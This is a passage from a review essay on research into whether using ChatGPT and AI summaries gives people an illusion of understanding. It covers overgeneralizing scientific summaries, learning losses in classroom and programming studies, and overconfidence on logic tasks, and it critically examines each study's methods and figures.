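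El Día reports that the ChatGPT users were more confident in their knowledge. However, Aslanov and Felmer's estimates are of the size of the fall, and they fit either interpretation. The raters' scores support the second interpretation, at least in part, because the askers' explanations were worse. That interpretation would also match the 2021 experiments by Fisher, Smiley and Grillo, in which people who searched the internet learned less but were no less confident.

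The students would be misjudging themselves in both cases, but for different reasons. A warning might help if asking a chatbot inflates confidence. But if asking mainly reduces what people take in, a warning would at best make them less sure of the little they had learned, and they would do better to read more carefully. Ernesto Guerra, who worked on the study with Aslanov and Felmer, seems to lean towards the second possibility. He told El Ciudadano that a person may follow an explanation when they see it and still be unable to reconstruct it later.

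The ratings also differ from those in the original zipper procedure, where people rated their understanding both times. The Chilean students predicted how good an explanation they could give, then graded the one they had written. If a student understood the phases of the Moon but wrote two hurried sentences about them, their rating would drop sharply. The askers wrote about a quarter less than the readers, which could account for some of the difference between the groups.

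Keeping the texts identical also limits what the experiment can show. ChatGPT users can ordinarily ask for a simpler version, question a step they don't follow, or try out their own explanation and have it corrected. A system that returns a prepared page allows little of this. The experiment tests asking a question and getting an answer, which is probably how many people use chatbots, but not a long conversation with one. It also covers only four topics, so it is hard to know whether the result would hold for others, such as inflation or vaccines.

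### Less confidence about new topics

Two experiments at the University of New Hampshire in 2026 used a design closer to the 2015 search experiments. The first had 223 students from the university, and the second had 290 people from the online research platform Prolific. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to find answers to a set of questions with ChatGPT or to think about the answers without outside help. Everyone then rated how well they could explain the answers to new, unrelated questions.

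The people who had used ChatGPT were less confident than those who had not, even though searching the internet had raised people's confidence about unrelated topics in 2015.

The experiments make up an undergraduate honors thesis, apparently the work Kara Elizabeth Dudley presented at the University of New Hampshire's *George M. Haslerud Undergraduate Research Conference* (2026). Her faculty adviser was Emily Liquin. The two samples together are about five times as large as the Chilean one, so the result shouldn't get less weight because a student obtained it.

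The choice of comparison group is a more serious concern. In some of the 2015 experiments, the comparison group received the same explanations that the other participants had to search for. In the New Hampshire study, as in the first 2015 experiment, the comparison group received no answers. The two New Hampshire groups therefore differed in whether they had asked a question, read an explanation, used an AI system and done any thinking of their own. Any of these differences could have produced the gap.

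It is unclear which group's confidence changed. Spending a few minutes working out why the Moon has phases may have made the comparison group feel more capable, raising their ratings while those of the ChatGPT users stayed the same. Or the thinking may have lowered their confidence, as explaining a single item did in the experiments by Meyers and colleagues. If that happened in New Hampshire, using ChatGPT must have lowered confidence even more. But Meyers and colleagues had people produce an explanation. People who only consider an answer can stop once they have a vague idea, before they reach the part they don't know.

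Lower confidence is not necessarily more accurate either. A small drop would bring most people closer to the truth, but someone who could have given a good explanation and now doubts that they could has become less accurate.

| | Aslanov and Felmer | New Hampshire experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 102 students | 223 students, then 290 people online |
| Compared ChatGPT users with | People who read the same texts, and people who got none | People who thought about the questions unaided |
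| Topics people rated | The ones they had just asked about | New, unrelated ones |
| What the researchers compared | Fall in self-rating after explaining | Level of confidence |
| Result for ChatGPT users | Larger fall | Lower confidence |
| Publication | Conference poster and preprint | Undergraduate thesis |

### Can both results be true?

The two results are compatible. After ChatGPT explains zippers, a student could overestimate their ability to explain zippers but feel less sure than before that they could explain earthquakes, which the session did not cover.

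Asking a chatbot could produce a smaller illusion than using a search engine if people credit the chatbot rather than themselves. Someone who uses a search engine chooses the search terms, picks a page and finds the relevant passage, and may feel partly responsible for the answer. ChatGPT does nearly all of that work, so it is more obvious who produced the explanation. When people then judge how well they could answer a new question alone, they may remember that the last good answer was not theirs.

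*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), which covers seven experiments with 10,462 participants, offers some indirect support for this. According to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, people who wrote advice after reading an AI summary felt that the advice was less their own, and reported learning fewer new things, than people who had used ordinary web search. But they had also spent less time learning and put less thought into the advice, so their lower estimate of how much they had learned may simply have been accurate.

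If people credit the chatbot, though, they might be expected to do so for the topic they have just asked about too. Aslanov and Felmer's askers knew the source of the text, so their first ratings should then have been lower than the readers', and their ratings of their own explanations lower still. The average ratings for each group would show whether this happened. If the askers' first ratings were higher, that would mean people credit the chatbot only when they turn to something new, or not at all.

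Another possibility is that ChatGPT shows people what a thorough explanation looks like. Someone who has just read a detailed account of glassmaking may realize how much a full account of earthquakes would include, and rate their own understanding lower without thinking about who deserves the credit. The scoring rubric that Mattes and Pieschl showed people had a similar effect. To separate the two possibilities, researchers could give people the same detailed text under a human author's name. If confidence about new topics fell just as much, the drop would be due to the higher standard rather than the chatbot.

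Eliseev and Marsh suggested that internet search raises confidence because people glimpse each page in the search results. If so, a chatbot should raise confidence less than search does. This fits the New Hampshire result, where ChatGPT users' confidence didn't rise, but it doesn't explain why they ended up less confident than people who had looked at nothing.

### Confidence and performance measured together

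Other researchers have compared how much people feel they learned or achieved with how well they did, without using the zipper procedure, and most found a mismatch. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested 85 people and found that those using a standard chatbot felt they understood a lot but had the least measured learning. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that people also overestimate their performance when using ChatGPT.

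In a small classroom experiment in Madrid, reported in the journal article *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Perceived Effort, and Critical Thinking*, Velasco-Bartolome and Ruiz-Campo (2026) gave 30 students a market research case with 13 questions. Half used only ChatGPT, and half used the statistics software they had learned on the course. The ChatGPT group did worse, but both groups were about equally sure of their work. The researchers had expected the ChatGPT group to be less confident because they could not easily check the results.

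With only 15 students in each group, a real difference in confidence could easily go undetected. The students kept their tools throughout, so the scores reflect how well they did with ChatGPT's help, not what they understood without it. The experiment is better evidence that students failed to notice poor results than that they felt they understood statistics.

*You Did Not Learn That With AI* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an experiment at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, published in *Interactive Learning Environments*. The researchers randomly assigned 88 students to use GPT-4o either while learning a concept, solving problems, or reviewing their answers. Students who used it to solve problems did better on a later test than those who used it only to learn the concept. Within the problem-solving group, however, the students who relied on it most scored lower but felt they had learned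 more.

The random assignment determined when students used GPT-4o, not how heavily they relied on it, so it doesn't support Illingworth's conclusion that the tool causes the false confidence. Weaker students probably needed more help and would have scored lower anyway. They may also have felt they learned a lot because they knew less to begin with. If the three groups were equal in size, this finding is based on about 30 students.

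### When ChatGPT is the thing to explain

In the conference paper *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Elsayed and Verheyen (2024) applied the zipper procedure to ChatGPT itself. They trained 170 high school and university students on the 7-point scale and asked them to rate how well they understood how ChatGPT works. The average rating was 4.17. Then 80 of the students wrote a step-by-step explanation of how ChatGPT selects, checks and words its responses, while the other 90 read a university's warning against handing in AI-written text. All the students then rated their understanding again.

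Students who wrote an explanation then rated their understanding of ChatGPT lower, as people do after trying to explain how a zipper works. Among those who read the warning, ratings rose (p = .012), which the researchers had not expected. The warning was mostly about fraud and detection, though it mentioned that ChatGPT's text may rest on unreliable or non-existent sources. Students may have learned a little from that, but it would not help them explain how the system produces a sentence. Just reading about ChatGPT seems to have made them feel they understood it better.

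Students who rated their understanding of ChatGPT more highly at the start were also more willing to hand in its text as their own (r = .40). The researchers had hoped that students would become less willing once they discovered how little they understood, but their willingness did not fall when their ratings did.

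## What do readers of AI summaries miss, and do they notice?

People who read an AI summary instead of the original may get an incomplete or distorted account of it. They may also learn less because the AI has already chosen and connected the facts for them. These problems create an illusion of understanding only if readers don't notice them. Someone who skims a summary of a medical trial and concludes that they know only roughly what it found is probably right, and so has no such illusion.

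There is good evidence that AI summaries have distorted scientific findings, and fairly good evidence that people often learn less from a summary than from web pages. The evidence that people don't notice is much weaker. In the largest set of experiments, the people who seemed to have learned less also said they had learned less.

### Broader claims than the original

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, had ten LLMs write 4,900 summaries of scientific texts. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 were of full-length medical articles. The researchers looked for three kinds of broad claim in the results that each text reported:

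- **Generics** describe a whole category without a number or a word like "most", as in "parental warmth is protective".
- **Present-tense claims** treat a result as how things are, rather than as what happened to one group of participants.
- **Recommendations** tell people to do something, such as prescribe a therapy, when the original only described its effects.

A summary overgeneralized if it contained a broad claim and the original did not. The odds of a broad claim were twice as high in the AI summaries as in the original abstracts.

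Human writers also exaggerate research, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarize research for other experts. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they made broad claims. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the human ones. If 20% of the human summaries had contained one, for example, that odds ratio would put the AI summaries at about 55%, which is less than three times as high. *Journal Watch* is a demanding comparison, and press officers who want attention for a study might exaggerate more.

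Newer models mostly overgeneralized more than older ones. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad claim when the researchers simply asked for a summary. Twenty of the original abstracts contained one.

| Developer | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 34; GPT-4 Turbo: 50 | ChatGPT-4o: 65; ChatGPT-4.5: 41 |
| Meta | LLaMA 2: 51 | LLaMA 3.3: 89 |
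| Anthropic | Claude 2: 19 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 31; Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 40 |
| DeepSeek | none tested | DeepSeek: 46 |

The comparison is rough, because the researchers used some models through their public websites and others through a programming interface. They recommend Claude for summarizing science because no version's summaries differed significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 made broad claims in 40 summaries and ChatGPT-4.5 in 41, and only ChatGPT's result was statistically significant (p = .047, compared with p = .064 for Claude). Claude's count also rose with each version.

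Asking for accuracy increased overgeneralization in most models. With an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies, DeepSeek's count of overgeneralizations rose from 46 to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's rose from 65 to 80, while Claude 3.5's fell from 31 to 24. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, greatly reduced overgeneralization, but many chatbot websites do not let users change this setting.

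Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the tendency may come from training in which people rate a model's answers. If raters prefer confident, broad statements to careful ones, the model learns to produce them. The researchers did not test this explanation.

These counts measure changes in wording, many of which are harmless. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers, and DeepSeek changed this to "is associated". Few readers would act differently because of the tense. The researchers also did not check whether the broader claims were true.

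### Why the reader can't tell

Other changes matter more, as in LLaMA 3.3's summary of one abstract about a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes. The abstract concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg "was superior to placebo" in controlling blood sugar through 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. The summary said that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with the condition.

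| | Conclusion of the abstract | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | A placebo | Not mentioned |
| How long | 26 weeks | Not mentioned |
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg a week | Not mentioned |
| Body mass index | No effect | Not mentioned |
| Safety | Not mentioned | "Safe" |

Nothing in LLaMA's sentence shows that anything is missing. The same sentence could summarize a five-year trial that compared dulaglutide with the best existing drug, so a reader cannot tell which kind of trial took place. They might assume that the drug beats the alternatives, or that it helps patients lose weight.

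Trying to explain the summary would not reveal the gap either. People who try to explain how a zipper works get stuck at a step they don't know, but a reader of this summary could easily explain that dulaglutide lowers blood sugar and that doctors can therefore prescribe it. To find the gap, the reader would need to read the abstract or know enough about drug trials to ask what the researchers compared the drug with and for how long.

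### Newer models

Researchers have since tested newer models, but with different measures, so it is hard to say whether overgeneralization has declined. In some tests, the models rarely invented or distorted anything. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports how four models answered questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no such errors in 75 answers, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano made seven and Gemini 2.5 Flash two. But all four left out information, and the larger models left out more.

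*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports another favorable result, for summaries by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 of expert guidance on recovering from a knee injury. But the researchers generated each summary only once, and guidance that experts have already condensed may be easier to summarize than a trial.

*Faithful by Design* (2026) tested how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized clinical trials for different audiences. All three regularly added claims that the researchers could not trace to the trial record, and this was the lowest-scoring of the six aspects assessed. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists summaries that reversed what the source said. In one, a GPT model reported that a paper had found Claude's summaries closest to human ones, when the paper had ranked GPT's first.

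GPT-5 also frequently overstated the strength of medical evidence, according to *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*. When asked whether surgery to fix the shoulder blade in place improves arm function in people with muscular dystrophy, it wrote that there were no randomized trials but still answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". Readers could have spotted the conflict only by reading more than the verdict.

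All of these models now have successors, so the error rates may be out of date. But a model that never invents anything can still leave out the length of a trial, and readers may notice an omission less easily than an invented fact.

### Less work, less learned

Even a complete and accurate summary may teach people less than the sources would. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested this in seven experiments, reported in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. In the first, 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or Google for as long as they liked to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. Melumad (2025) reports in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* that people who learned from an LLM wrote shorter, less factual and more generic advice.

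To test whether ChatGPT had simply given people fewer facts, the researchers gave 1,979 people the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a single summary, and allowed everyone only one query. In another experiment, everyone used Google to learn about healthier living and saw either its ordinary results or its AI Overview, a generated summary. In both experiments, the people who read summaries still wrote poorer advice, so neither missing facts nor the use of ChatGPT in particular can account for the difference.

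The researchers then showed the advice about healthier living to other people, who did not know how the writers had learned about the topic. These readers found the advice based on AI summaries less informative and less helpful, and were less likely to follow it. This is evidence that the shorter advice was not just more concise.

Melumad's explanation is that searching the web gives people deeper knowledge because they have to choose pages, interpret them and fit the information together. But advice is an indirect measure of knowledge. The summary readers put less thought into writing their advice, so they may have known more than they wrote down. As PsyPost points out, their pay did not depend on the quality of the advice. Asking them to explain why a plant was dying, or to spot bad gardening advice, would have been more informative. The summary readers also spent less time learning, so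 they may have learned as much per minute as the people who searched.

In an earlier experiment, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (*Cognitive ease at a cost*, 2024) gave 91 German students the same amount of time, 20 minutes, to research whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are dangerous, using either Google or ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The students then wrote a recommendation without notes. Those who used ChatGPT reported less mental effort and mentioned an average of 1.20 relevant points, compared with 1.87 for the Google group. However, GPT-3.5 may have given its users fewer relevant points.

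A more recent experiment did not find a clear loss. Marois, Lavallée and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Engaging With AI*, had people answer 12 short essay questions using either web search or a chatbot whose answers they could check online. About half an hour later, they took a surprise memory test without help. The web group scored 50.6% and the chatbot group 43.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 56 people in the analysis, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The web group copied and pasted about half of their essay answers in full, so searching the web does not guarantee that people think much.

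In the chatbot group, the 17 people who checked at least one answer online scored 51.2% on the memory test, while the 10 who never did scored 29.8%. Checking may have helped them remember, but participants chose whether to check, and the more interested or careful ones might have remembered more anyway.

Marois and colleagues also describe a 2023 experiment by Ju in which everyone read the same article. People who had an AI help write their summary recalled about 25% less than those who wrote it themselves. This suggests that writing a summary helps people learn from a text, and that they can lose this benefit by using AI even if they have read the original.

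### When a summary helps

Most of these experiments compared summaries with sources that participants read because the researchers asked them to. Outside an experiment, many people would never open a medical journal or read five websites about gardening, so without a summary they would often read nothing on the subject. In Aslanov and Felmer's experiment, students who read an AI text wrote much better explanations than those who got no text, although the AI text was a detailed explanation rather than a summary.

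A summary can also help people who have the original. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review, describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which people learned from a video alone, with an AI-generated text summary, or with an AI-generated mind map. Both kinds of summary improved scores on a test taken right afterwards. In a second experiment, by Morita and colleagues, people who read digital stories with AI summaries did better on a test than people who read the stories alone, and image summaries helped most.

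These results are compatible with Melumad and Yun's. Yuan's participants watched the video and read the summary, which may have shown them what to look for or helped them organize what they had heard. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, participants read the summary instead of the web pages. An immediate test also cannot show how much people will remember a week later.

Broad, simple claims have some value too. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generic claims can make science more accessible, and that people want to know what a result means for them. A parent who reads that dulaglutide can help teenagers with diabetes has learned something useful and can ask a doctor about the details.

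### What readers notice

In Melumad and Yun's study, summary readers reported less learning than web searchers did, and their poorer advice suggests they had in fact learned less. They may still have overestimated their knowledge. Suppose web searchers rate their knowledge at 6 out of 10 and score 5 on a test, while summary readers rate theirs at 5 and score 3. The summary readers correctly report knowing less, but they overestimate their knowledge by two points, compared with one point for the searchers. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to compare people's estimates of their test scores with their actual scores, because self-reported learning and advice quality are not measured on the same scale.

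Stadler and colleagues measured students' mental effort but did not ask how much they thought they had learned. Marois and colleagues asked people to rate their performance on the essays. The two groups gave themselves almost the same ratings (6.2 and 6.1 out of 10) and their essays scored about the same, so there is no sign that the chatbot made people overrate their work. But participants gave these ratings before a surprise memory test, so the ratings don't show whether they expected to remember the material.

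Students can also like a chatbot without thinking that it has taught them much. In *Evaluating a Custom Chatbot in Undergraduate Medical Education*, medical students found a chatbot easier to use than ordinary course materials and rated its information more highly. Their ratings for depth of content did not improve significantly, and many of their comments raised concerns that the chatbot was superficial. One student said it could not "show how everything is related".

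By contrast, *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which students who used ChatGPT said they had become more mentally engaged but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods. This doesn't necessarily mean they overestimated their understanding, because a person can feel engaged by a subject and know that they haven't understood it.

In *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, Cruz (2026) cites Melumad and Yun and Stadler and colleagues as evidence that relying on LLMs can reduce engagement and learning. That is a fair reading, but neither paper shows an illusion of understanding. Cruz also calls the research on how LLMs affect understanding "very new and preliminary".

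Readers probably notice more easily that they have put in little effort than that a summary has left something out. They know whether they spent two minutes reading or twenty, and they can take that into account when they judge how much they learned, but they have no similar evidence about what the AI omitted.

The way people read broad claims may make this harder. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people one-sentence research findings. Different versions of the survey phrased each finding as a generic ("statins reduce the risk of major heart problems"), in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". People with at most an undergraduate degree thought the generics applied more widely and were more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still, although the researchers had expected the laypeople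 to give the highest ratings. There is no correct answer to how widely such a sentence applies, so the laypeople were not necessarily wrong. But when an AI summary turns a limited finding into a generic, they seem less likely than scientists to supply the missing limits.

Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people were far more interested in buying a product after reading an AI-generated review summary than after reading one by a human reviewer. The researchers suggest this is partly because LLMs focus more on the beginning of the text they summarize. If so, shoppers did not correct for the imbalance, which would have been hard to do without seeing the rest of the text.

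Links to sources let readers check an AI's answer, but most people don't use them. Melumad and Yun gave some participants a version of ChatGPT that included web links with its answers. *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*, from Science News Explores, reports that about 800 people took part in that experiment and only about one in four clicked on a link. People who used this version still gained shallower knowledge than those who searched the web.

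People who do click through to a scientific paper may read only the abstract, which can overstate the findings too. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an LLM rate the strength of the main claim in different sections of papers. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. An LLM may not judge the strength of a claim as a scientist would. But if Thelwall's result is right, even a summary faithful to the abstract could leave readers too confident, and checking the abstract would not reveal the problem.

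## Do people who work with AI know how well they are doing?

Someone who works with a chatbot can misjudge both how good the finished work is and how well they would have done alone. Suppose Jonas answers 20 logic problems with ChatGPT's help. He thinks he got 17 right, but he got 13. He also thinks he could have solved 12 alone, when he would have solved 9. He may have overrated the joint work only because he trusted ChatGPT too much. But overrating his unaided ability is a mistake about what he understands, and he could make it even if ChatGPT had answered every problem correctly.

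People who work with AI can misjudge the work they did with it or their ability without it, and reports about AI and overconfidence often treat these as one error. People overrate work they have done with AI, but in the best available comparison, people without AI overrated theirs just as much. The evidence on how well people judge their unaided ability is mixed. School students who learned less with ChatGPT did not notice, programmers partly noticed, and in a large experiment on fractions, people with AI predicted their test scores about as accurately as people without it.

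### Logic problems with ChatGPT

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports the two experiments behind the overestimation that Aalto University publicized. In the first, 246 people in the US answered 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. They had the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in a chat window beside the problems and had to send it at least one message per problem. Afterwards they estimated how many problems they had solved with the AI.

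This experiment had no comparison group of its own, so the researchers compared the ChatGPT users with 3,543 people who had answered the same problems without AI for a 2021 study by Jansen and colleagues. The people without AI solved 9.45 problems on average, while the ChatGPT users solved 12.98 and estimated that they had solved 16.50. The researchers describe this as an improvement of three points and an overestimate of four, though both are about 3.5.

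The second experiment had 452 participants after exclusions, in one group with ChatGPT and one without it. Participants could earn extra pay for accurate estimates.

| | Problems solved (of 20) | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Experiment 2, with ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Experiment 2, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

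People with ChatGPT solved 3.6 more problems than people without it, and their estimates of their own scores were 3.5 higher. They adjusted their estimates by about the right amount, but both groups still overestimated their scores by nearly four points. The researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI but only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. If the excluded people judged themselves unusually well or badly, the comparison is biased.

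Participants were also poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. In the second experiment, ChatGPT users' confidence averaged 86 out of 100 for correct answers and 83 for incorrect ones. Participants without AI averaged 78 and 73. In both groups, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance, but not well enough to be a useful guide to which answers to check.

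Much of the ChatGPT users' error came from overestimating ChatGPT. In the first experiment, they thought it would have solved 17.74 of the 20 problems on its own, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. A few people must have entered impossible numbers above 20, but the averages were also about 18 in the parts of the sample where the answers look normal. About 59% described relying heavily on ChatGPT's answers, and Aalto University reports that most people rarely sent more than one message per problem. Someone who copies answers from a system they believe gets 18 out of 20 will naturally expect to score about 17.

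The researchers also asked how many problems people could have solved without AI, which is closer to a question about understanding. The average estimate was 11.64 before people worked through twenty problems with ChatGPT and 11.61 afterwards. Judging by Jansen's sample, these estimates were probably about two points too high, but people who worked alone in the second experiment overestimated by twice as much. The ChatGPT users never tried the problems alone, so nobody can check their individual estimates. Still, nothing here suggests that using ChatGPT made people think they were better at logic.

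### What a better model would change

The size of the overestimate depends on how often the AI is wrong, and GPT-4o got about a third of these problems wrong. With a more accurate model, most of the four-point overestimate could disappear without anyone getting better at judging their own work. Suppose a newer model solves 19 of the 20 problems and people copy its answers. If they still estimate their joint score at 17, they underestimate it by two points. If they estimate 20, the highest possible score, they overestimate it by one.

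Their unaided ability would stay at about nine or ten problems, and their beliefs about it would stay the same too. A better model can therefore remove the error that Fernandes and colleagues measured without affecting the error that matters for understanding. The overestimate could also return on harder problems that the newer model often gets wrong.

### Does knowing more about AI help?

In both experiments, participants who rated their technical understanding of AI higher also overestimated their scores more. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". But the correlations were only 0.21 and 0.20, so self-rated technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. They also don't show that learning about AI causes the overconfidence.

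AI literacy here was self-reported. People who rate themselves generously will tend to claim both a good grasp of AI and a good score, which would produce this correlation even if they knew nothing about AI. Fernandes and colleagues list self-report among their limitations. The researchers did not give the AI literacy questionnaire to the group without ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether people who report high AI literacy also overestimate their scores when they work alone.

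They also found that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared among ChatGPT users. The lowest scorers still overestimated their scores by more than the highest scorers did (4.5 points compared with 1.7), but in the researchers' statistical model, an upward bias that everyone shared was enough to explain this. Among people without AI, low scorers also seemed to be worse at judging how they had done. The researchers note that ChatGPT may have made people "equally skilled yet unaware". When most people copy from the same source, their scores bunch together, so it is hard to tell from the scores who is good at logic.

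### When the advice is wrong

Overrating a chatbot does the most harm when it is wrong. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) tested 342 students at a Chinese university on 24 multiple-choice problems about logic, data and the credibility of sources. The students first answered each problem and rated their confidence. One group then asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4. A second group asked ChatGPT and then answered three reflection questions, including what would make them reject its recommendation. A third group worked alone. Everyone then gave a final answer and rated their confidence again.

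| | Alone | ChatGPT | ChatGPT and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final confidence (0 to 100) | 68.4 | 76.1 | 72.3 |
| Correct final answers | 65.8% | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Final answer matched ChatGPT's when ChatGPT was wrong | – | 62.4% | 39.7% |

Students who used ChatGPT without reflecting were 7.7 points more confident than those who worked alone, but they also got 6.6 percentage points more answers right, so most of their extra confidence was justified. Ren stresses that confidence rose even though some of the advice was wrong. Average confidence over all the problems did rise, but Ren doesn't report confidence separately for the problems where ChatGPT was wrong. Students may have become more confident after bad advice, or the whole increase may have come from good advice.

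Reflection greatly reduced agreement with wrong advice, and students in the reflection group still mostly followed ChatGPT when it was right. They also spent about 18 seconds longer on each problem, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. The 62.4% who agreed with wrong advice include students who had picked the same wrong answer before asking, so ChatGPT did not mislead all of them.

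Ren suggests that ChatGPT's fluent, complete-sounding answers may have made students more confident, but cautions that the experiment cannot show this because it did not vary fluency.

Some of Ren's figures are also hard to reconcile. ChatGPT was wrong on about a third of the problems. Students who used it without reflecting gave the right answer 72.4% of the time and matched 62.4% of its wrong answers. Together, these figures imply that they agreed with ChatGPT on at least 80% of all problems, but Ren reports 59%. It is also surprising that a 2026 model missed a third of a set of short multiple-choice problems, which might mean that some were ambiguous. The benefit of reflection is plausible, but its exact size needs confirmation.

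### Students who learned less

Fernandes and Ren let people use the AI while they answered, but Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, took it away before the test. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in the fall of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher explained a topic, the students practiced, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help.

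During practice, one group used only textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers. Both tools ran on GPT-4.

| Compared with students who used textbooks | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice grades | 48% higher | 127% higher |
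| Exam grades without AI | 17% lower | About the same |
| Students' own view | They had learned as much | They had done better |

Most students with GPT Base just asked for the answer, which was correct only 51% of the time. They got through the practice problems without doing much of the work that would have prepared them for the exam, and did not notice that they had learned less than their classmates. Students with GPT Tutor learned about as much as their classmates but believed they had done better. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work, even high-achieving students who used AI were too optimistic.

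This is the clearest evidence that people can learn less with AI without realizing it. The comparison is between groups, so it does not show how far any student's estimate was from their own score. The two groups could also have given similar ratings if the textbook students underrated their learning and the GPT Base students judged theirs correctly.

The students also don't seem to have judged their learning by their practice grades alone. If they had, students in the GPT Base group should have felt they learned more than the textbook group, since they did 48% better in practice. They may have discounted their grades somewhat because ChatGPT had helped them, but too little. Or they may not have known how well they had done in practice, since so many of ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

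### Programmers who partly noticed

Software developers also learned less with AI, but they seem to have been partly aware of this. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) randomly assigned 52 experienced Python users to work with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a code library none of them had used before, which runs several tasks at once. The assistant could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

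The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group therefore scored 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter less than the other group. This is a larger drop than the 17% that Bastani and colleagues report, which is relative to the other students' grades. Everyone with AI finished the second program, but four of the 26 people without it did not. The AI group was not significantly faster overall.

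The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. These questions come close to testing one part of understanding, the ability to spot a wrong account of how something works. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI became better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

They also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked.

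| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it find and fix errors, again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked a little at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
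| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The difference between the top and bottom halves of the table is large, but each row describes only two to seven people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) also points out that these people chose how to work. Random assignment therefore supports the average effect of AI but not these comparisons between rows. The two people who scored 86% are weak evidence that their method would work for others.

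On a 7-point scale, the developers without AI reported learning more than those who used it. This suggests that the AI users had some sense that they had missed something, which the Turkish students apparently lacked. But Shen and Tamkin asked about learning after the quiz, and answering questions on Trio may have shown people how little they knew, so the AI users might not have noticed the gap on their own. The two groups also found the quiz about equally hard, even though the AI users did much worse. The comparison of ratings was exploratory, and it doesn't show whether the AI users lowered their ratings enough to reflect how much less they had learned.

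The developers may have found it easier than the school students to tell how much they had learned, because most had been programming for years and knew what it feels like to have learned a new library. A 15-year-old meeting a new topic in mathematics has less to compare it with. But these are different people doing different tasks, so experience is only one possible explanation.

### Does AI separate performance from self-assessment?

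*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) offers one account of these results, "metacognitive decoupling", in which AI improves what people produce much more than what they understand. People then judge themselves by the product, so their self-ratings become less accurate, or at least no more accurate. Koch argues that researchers should separately track the quality of the product, people's understanding, how they rate their ability, and how accurate that rating is. Koch considers it too simple to say, as people often do, that AI amplifies the Dunning-Kruger effect by making those who know least even more overconfident.

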